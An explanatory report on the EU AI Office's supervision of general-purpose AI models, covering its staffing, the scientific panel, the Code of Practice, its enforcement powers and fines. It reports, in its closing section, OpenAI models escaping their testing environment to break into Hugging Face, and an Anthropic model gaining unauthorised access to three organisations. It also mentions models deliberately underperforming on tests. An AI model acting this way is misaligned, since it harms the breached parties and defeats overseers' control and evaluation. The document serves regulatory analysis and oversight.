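# The EU AI Office as regulator of general-purpose AI models

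## What is the AI Office, and who works there?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It belongs to the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). It applies the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Model companies' duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce them, including with fines.

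Much of the AI Act concerns products and uses of AI, such as a program that screens job applicants, and national authorities enforce most of those rules. The AI Office in Brussels oversees general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Office also handles AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that EU law already singles out.

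### Which models count

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act never defines "significant generality". The Commission's 2025 guidelines provide a working test, under which a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

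The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. OpenAI is a provider, but a bank that uses an OpenAI model in its customer chat normally is not, though the distinction can be unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found many definitions of an AI system but few of an AI model, and many of the model definitions relied only on the model's place in a system. If a firm alters what it bought, it may be hard to tell whether it changed the model, and so perhaps took on a provider's duties, or changed only the product around it.

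The Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties that risk to the models' high-impact capabilities and to foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

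Outsiders can estimate the figure with a rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards, which is where the 6 comes from. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

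6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is more than three times the threshold. A model trained on the same data would need fewer than about 110 billion parameters to avoid the presumption.

When the Act was new, very few models came near its training-compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) counted one model on the EU market in July 2024 with an officially reported figure above it, Inflection-2, plus several that outside estimates put there, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A fixed threshold lets companies know in advance whether a model will exceed it, but this one dates from 2023, and the longer it stays unchanged,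 the less it distinguishes frontier models from others.

The other complaint about the test is that it misses specialised models. The usual example is ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and the model fills in the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, worries that such models could one day help someone make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. But under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, and the guidelines' test for general-purpose models requires language, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. The guidelines also list models of "physical systems" among their examples of what falls outside. Yet the Act's annex of criteria for systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input,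 and one of its recitals refers to lowering the barriers to weapons development. The Act's drafters therefore seem to have had biology in mind, but the guidelines exclude most biological models.

The two accounts of ESM3 disagree about how much compute its training took. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, and conclude that even this version exceeds the 10^23 threshold. Hopkins gives 10^24 for the largest version. The rule of thumb supports Hopkins, since it gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for the smallest version and 4.5 × 10^23 for the 98-billion-parameter version on a single pass through the same data. If that is right, the small version, which anyone can download, fails the compute test as well as the language test, and dropping the language requirement would not be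 enough to cover it.

The danger of this gap depends on how much ESM3 would help an attacker, which is unsettled. Qureshi and colleagues think it could ease four of the seven steps from intention to release of a biological weapon, but they call their ratings subjective and cite researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much real-world risk. Several proposed fixes need no new law. Hopkins suggests reading "language" to include the language of proteins, or using a clause in the guidelines that covers a model which "exceptionally" shows generality without passing the usual test. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3 directly and then revise the guidelines. Reading "language" to include proteins looks like the weakest option, because the guidelines justify the requirement by what models can do with text and speech.

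### How the Office came about

The European Parliament had wanted an independent EU body with its own legal personality, which it described in its negotiating text of June 2023. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, had argued vehemently for an AI agency or office at European level, according to Table.Media (2024). The deal that Parliament and the member states struck on 8 December 2023 put the new office inside the Commission.

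The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the Act itself, on the ground that preparations could not wait. On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that Lucilla Sioli would run the Office. Sioli had been a Commission official since 1997 and was already the director for AI and digital industry. Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, called the Office "a restructuring of an existing unit". The new structure started work on 16 June.

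The Office has little legal status of its own. The January decision makes it part of DG CONNECT's administrative structure and subjects it to the department's annual management plan, which sets out the department's work for the year. According to a footnote, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a category that includes the Publications Office. Its permanent officials are staff whom DG CONNECT already had or could redeploy. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for other staff from its administrative budget and for operating costs from its AI allocation.

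The AI Act is consistent with this. Its definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, describes the Office as "the Commission's function" of contributing to the law's implementation and supervision, and states that references to the Office mean the Commission. The Commission holds the powers over model providers, and Article 88 requires it to entrust the work to the Office. In practice, then, the Office investigates and drafts, while the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, would decide whether to fine OpenAI or Google.

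Under the European Commission's decision, the Office has the task not only of policing but also of supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, with an eye to Europe's competitiveness. Four of the six units listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office* reflect this, with names that point to robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The other two, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, matter most to a model provider.

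### Staff, pay and hiring

The May 2024 plan was for the AI Office to have 140 staff, but about 80 of them still had to be recruited, so it began with about 60. It had more than 125 by autumn 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it meant to add another 35 before the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, days before enforcement began, a Commission official put the total at 145, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety.

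Other counts of the people who check models differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the evaluation unit. A few weeks earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40. The Commission has also proposed 38 additional posts for enforcement, which are easy to confuse with the 38 people already counted. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, presented these posts as a team that the EU was already rolling out. Soares reports more precisely that at the end of July they were a proposal and depended on the EU budget for 2027.

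Pay is one reason for the slow growth. Transformer found vacancies paying between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. That is a good salary in academia, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to keep a balance among the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI talent was very small, and people in it often prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. Paperwork also slows hiring, which takes months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited.

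The Office hired some strong people. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the RAND think tank, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office had more trouble filling senior posts. In June 2024 the press expected Tudorache to lead the safety unit, but he did not, and the post stayed empty until December 2025, when it was reported to have gone to Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, until August 2026. Both posts were still empty when model providers' duties began to apply in August 2025.

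The two units together have 72 people. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that those two units alone needed at least 200. In September 2026, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. A New York Times investigation found that limits on staff and budget had already hampered enforcement, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

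People often compare the AI Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and had started with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures that Transformer took from the Center for Future Generations. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It has no law to enforce, so its staffing and budget are a better guide to the resources needed for testing models than for regulating companies. The AI Office has to do both, which if anything makes the gap in resources more serious.

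The Commission defends the safety unit by pointing to its staff's expertise. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, in a reply to Parliament, stressed that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps. This addresses the suspicion that lawyers run the unit, but it does little to address concerns about its size, since most of forty could be as few as two dozen people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups pressing for tougher enforcement, offers a better defence of a small office. She told Soares that with so few staff the Office should concentrate on the handful of providers with the most capable models. Forty specialists might do much of this work, provided the tens of models now crossing the compute threshold do not all need their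 attention.

### The scientific panel

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Office and national authorities on systemic risks, which models belong in the stricter tier, and how to evaluate models. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

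The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members. Each EU country, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, should have at least one national on the panel if a qualified person applies, and none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of members must come from these countries. Of the 60 people on the Commission's published list, 49 do and 11 come from elsewhere, one fewer than the rule allows. The list includes Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian pioneer of deep learning.

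During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish a declaration of interests. They may have worked for a provider in the past. Miles Brundage, for example, is a member and used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The rules do not require the same independence from the Commission. Abate was still on the members' list in November 2026, three months after the Office had announced him as its scientific adviser.

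The scientific panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair, though the Commission formally makes the appointment. They had held their first meeting by early August 2026, and they held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. They first met in person on 23 November. By then, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they had contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

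The panel mostly gives advice on request, but it can also issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the Office about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the Office. They must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and their reasons, and a simple majority of the whole panel (31 of the 60 members) must agree.

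The Office then has two weeks to deal with the alert, starting when it considers the file complete, and it can ask for more information. It can close the matter, or it can inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and then demand information from the provider, evaluate the model or ask for changes. An alert can also lead the Commission to place a model in the stricter tier. The panel cannot compel any of this, and it cannot approach the companies directly. To request a provider's documents for one of the panel's tasks, the member in charge needs the support of a third of the panel, 20 people, and the Office can still refuse.

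The pay rules are also a small obstacle. Under the European Commission's regulation, experts receive a fee for tasks that the Office has requested. As the text stands, experts who decide on their own that a model is dangerous would not be paid for building the case.

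## What must model providers do, and how was the Code of Practice written?

The AI Act sets out the main duties of model providers in two short articles. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose AI model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet both sets of duties.

### The duties in the Act

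Under the current law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including its training and testing, and give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can do and to meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights-holders' notices opting their works out of data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using the Office's template.

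A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its parameters public does not have to produce the documentation for authorities or for downstream companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

For those models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

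These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3), according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The leading companies replace their top models far more often than every two years, which limits the effect of the extra time.

### Why the Act needed a code

The Act requires evaluations and "adequate" cybersecurity, but does not specify which tests a company should run or which attackers it should be able to keep out. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, so *Article 56* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) tasks the AI Office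 with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself (Taylor Wessing, 2025), which gave companies a reason to take part.

The Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One of the four working groups handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies.

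The Commission's figures for participation differ, probably because the numbers grew as the work went on. Its March 2025 page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 1,000 participants at the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) mentions over 1,000 stakeholders, while a later question-and-answer page gives over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

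The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the second on 19 December. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that they had spent their time refining individual provisions rather than making the parts fit together. The third draft, on 11 March 2025, had 18 commitments and dropped the earlier version's performance indicators. The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*), about three weeks before companies' duties began. The Commission and the AI Board then found the Code adequate, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 1 August in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

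The finished Code has 12 commitments. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (EPRS, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, breaks these down into 40 measures. Only eight apply to all providers. Five of these cover copyright, and three cover documentation and come with a standard form. The documentation measures are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani. The remaining 32 measures are in the Safety and Security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk.

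### From risk framework to incident report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter first requires a company to write a framework for managing risk. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. A hypothetical biology tier might be "gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen". The company must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far.

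The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model falls in the stricter tier. The Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The company then carries out a full risk assessment before release. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it the tools a criminal would have, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

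If the risk is acceptable, even after allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests, the company may proceed. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it. But the company itself decides what counts as acceptable. The Code requires it to justify that decision but sets no figure for acceptable risk, so two signatories could follow the same procedure and accept quite different levels of risk.

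The security rules are more concrete. A company has to protect its unreleased model against insiders and against outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They do not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

The company must put all of this in a model report and send it to the Office by the time the model reaches the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also contains the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version with its reasons for going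 ahead. Companies must generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, and sooner if something undermines their case for safety.

The Office does not have to approve the report before release, so a company can launch a model on the same day the Office first sees the evidence.

After release, the company watches for serious incidents. The time limit for a first report depends on what happened and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

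| Incident | First report due |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which the drafters presumably specified because companies would otherwise hesitate to report.

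The chapter also covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. For example, someone other than the heads of research and product should monitor risk, and a board committee should oversee the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a checklist for these provisions, based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

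### External evaluation, from draft to final text

Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators, so it was open to dispute whether the Code could include them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a separate commitment under which companies would obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing a model, unless it qualified as sufficiently safe.

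The final text moves the requirement to an appendix, narrows it to model evaluations, and allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has passed the process or was on the market before the Code. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then count the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty. The second exception could matter a good deal, because Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of people able to evaluate frontier models independently as very small.

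Under the Code, evaluators should have "adequate" access, information and time. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It does not specify what access is adequate for a particular risk. Companies have often given outside evaluators little time and limited access.

The Code's rules on testing after release are stricter. Companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. On balance, the final Code calls for more outside scrutiny than the Act does, but companies have considerable discretion over how thorough it is.

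### Who signed, and what they gain

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, still including those five as well as Anthropic and Mistral AI. Signatories may withdraw at any time. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta has not signed, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

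The main benefit of signing is a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission, the Office will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that has not signed must show that its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. For a year, until August 2026, the Office also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi adds that signatories are expected to face smaller fines.

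A company that signs the Code can still be found non-compliant, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard, by contrast, would bring a legal presumption of compliance. The Code is also the yardstick for companies that have not signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, interprets the Office's August 2026 requests to mean that it expects companies either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way.

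Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works towards a consistent reading of the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information on real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, and how companies handle web crawling and copyright reservations. A seat is probably valuable because the Code has so many terms, like "adequate" and "appropriate", that are open to interpretation. The taskforce also gives companies some influence over how the AI Office interprets the rules it supervises them under.

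### The objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission replies that the Code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones. This is formally right, since a provider can choose another way to comply. But the Code is far more specific than the Act, for example on outside evaluators, and companies that decline to sign it still have to explain how their measures compare with it, so Meta's complaint has some force in practice. Without a detailed code, however, companies would face fines under a law that requires only "adequate" measures, which would give them little more certainty. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, lawyers at William Fry said the Code leaves companies outside it unsure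 what will satisfy the Office.

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The Commission replies that the Code is voluntary, and Meta's refusal to sign supports this. Companies do face pressure to sign, because those that refuse may receive heavier scrutiny, but the AI Act's obligations apply to them either way.

A coalition of creative-industry groups said in July 2025 that the Code and related documents failed to protect their work. One gap concerns third-party datasets. The third draft would have had signatories seek information about protected works in them, but the final text dropped this provision, and the William Fry lawyers also criticised the lack of safeguards. The reply is that following the Code does not settle whether a company has obeyed copyright law, so rights-holders can still sue. That helps authors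 who can prove that a company used a particular work, which is difficult without knowing what was in the dataset.

Civil-society groups thought the drafting favoured industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the model companies' separate workshops with the chairs gave them privileged access. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that the Code was addressed mainly to these companies. Other groups objected that the March draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. The final Code partly addresses this complaint by requiring companies to consider such risks, but it leaves them to judge whether any is systemic.

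The Future Society, a think tank, criticised the Code for letting the Office see the key safety information only once a model was on sale. The Office receives the framework earlier, but the framework describes procedures and contains no test results for the new model. The think tank's objection seems the most serious, because the harm that the chapter is meant to prevent could begin on release. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, members of the European Parliament who monitor the Act welcomed the Code, but warned against diluting it and said its effect would depend on how well the Office monitored companies.

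### Do signatories follow the Code?

There appears to be no full public assessment of how developers' practices compare with the Code as of early December 2026. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the Code's rules on outside evaluation. It predates enforcement and covers only that topic, and four of the eight developers (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) have not signed the Code.

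OpenAI has published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on this account two days before enforcement began. Such accounts show which measures a company claims to have taken, but they are weak evidence of how well those measures work. The Office is better placed to judge because it receives the unredacted reports. The public gets only summaries, which the Code requires only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

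## What can the Office do to a provider, and what has it done so far?

If a company's reports look inadequate, the AI Office can demand more information and run its own tests on the model. The Commission can then order changes, take the model off the EU market or fine the company. By early December 2026, four months after these powers took effect, the Office had sent requests for information, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies under closest scrutiny.

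### From notification to withdrawal

Classifying a model as posing systemic risk normally starts with the provider, which Article 52 requires to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification. The provider can ask for a reassessment of a designation after six months, but it must give new reasons.

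Outsiders can also prompt a case. When enforcement began, the European Commission announced a secure tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for businesses to report suspected rule-breaking by the provider of a model they build on.

The next step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. The power is formally the Commission's, but the Office sends the requests. Before sending one, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the company about matters such as its testing and safeguards. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and that a company that ignores both risks a fine.

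If the answers leave doubt about compliance, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission decides what access to demand and whether to appoint outside experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights (its parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and may get as much access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators do. The regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations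 and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission specifies the access and sets the deadline, though it may ask only for what suits the purpose of the evaluation. Companies have more control under the Code of Practice, which gives them considerable say over what counts as "adequate" access for outside testers.

The Commission can recruit independent evaluators through an open call or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not list any ties that automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible when so few people can evaluate frontier models. The provider being evaluated can object to a particular expert.

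Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these measures "requests", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The Office may hold another structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests any measures. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make its commitments legally binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

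Withdrawal may achieve little against companies that replace their models every few months, even though it sounds like the most powerful of these measures. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who points out that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to a different one. Pandit would prefer measures that prevent the next incident, such as limiting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

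### Proceedings and fines

The Commission can use all the powers above without opening formal proceedings. Opening them means it is considering a fine. Under the implementing regulation, the company receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company also gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Normally only its outside lawyers and experts may see the rest of the file unredacted. The Commission then either fines the company or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the company breaks its commitments.

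Before any of this, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence points at first sight to a breach. This may be the power most open to challenge in court. The regulation that provides for it rests on two clauses of the Act that let the Commission lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings, and a company could argue that blocking a model goes well beyond "detailed arrangements".

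The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

Article 101 sets one ceiling for model providers: 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information, answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure. Take an invented start-up with a turnover of €100 million:

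3% × €100 million = €3 million, so the ceiling is €15 million

And an invented giant with a turnover of €50 billion:

3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion, so the ceiling is €1.5 billion

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of turnover, and the start-up could in theory lose 15% of a year's turnover. But the Commission must keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach and take account of commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

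Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has no such lower tier. The figure matches the one in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities, among others. The 7% that some commentary quotes also comes from Article 99 and applies to prohibited practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. If the ceiling for withholding information were lower, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to say nothing.

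### What the omnibus added

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the digital omnibus. The law did not change the Office's powers over models, but it widened the Office's responsibilities for AI systems, the products that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. The original Act already let the Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The omnibus gave the Office exclusive authority over such systems and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

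The Office can now check both ChatGPT and the model underneath it. If another firm builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, national authorities normally remain in charge, unless the chatbot is part of one of the very large platforms. For the systems it supervises, the Office enforces the bans on harmful practices and the rules requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI and deepfakes to be labelled. The omnibus also postponed key rules for high-risk systems, so some of the extra work will come later. Even so, it is a lot of work for an office that was already short of staff.

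### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. That week Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Office had asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

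The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it approached those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

Virkkunen named no recipients in August. In October she told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI and Anthropic and that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

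Both American companies had disclosed serious incidents over the summer. OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office sent its requests after finding them insufficient.

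Accounts differ on when the requests were sent. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. August is more likely for the first round, because Mätzler gives an exact day and the topics Virkkunen listed in a speech on 14 October were the ones she had described in August. The names became public in October. There may also have been a second round, because Bloomberg's sources say the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, which is narrower than anything Virkkunen described in August.

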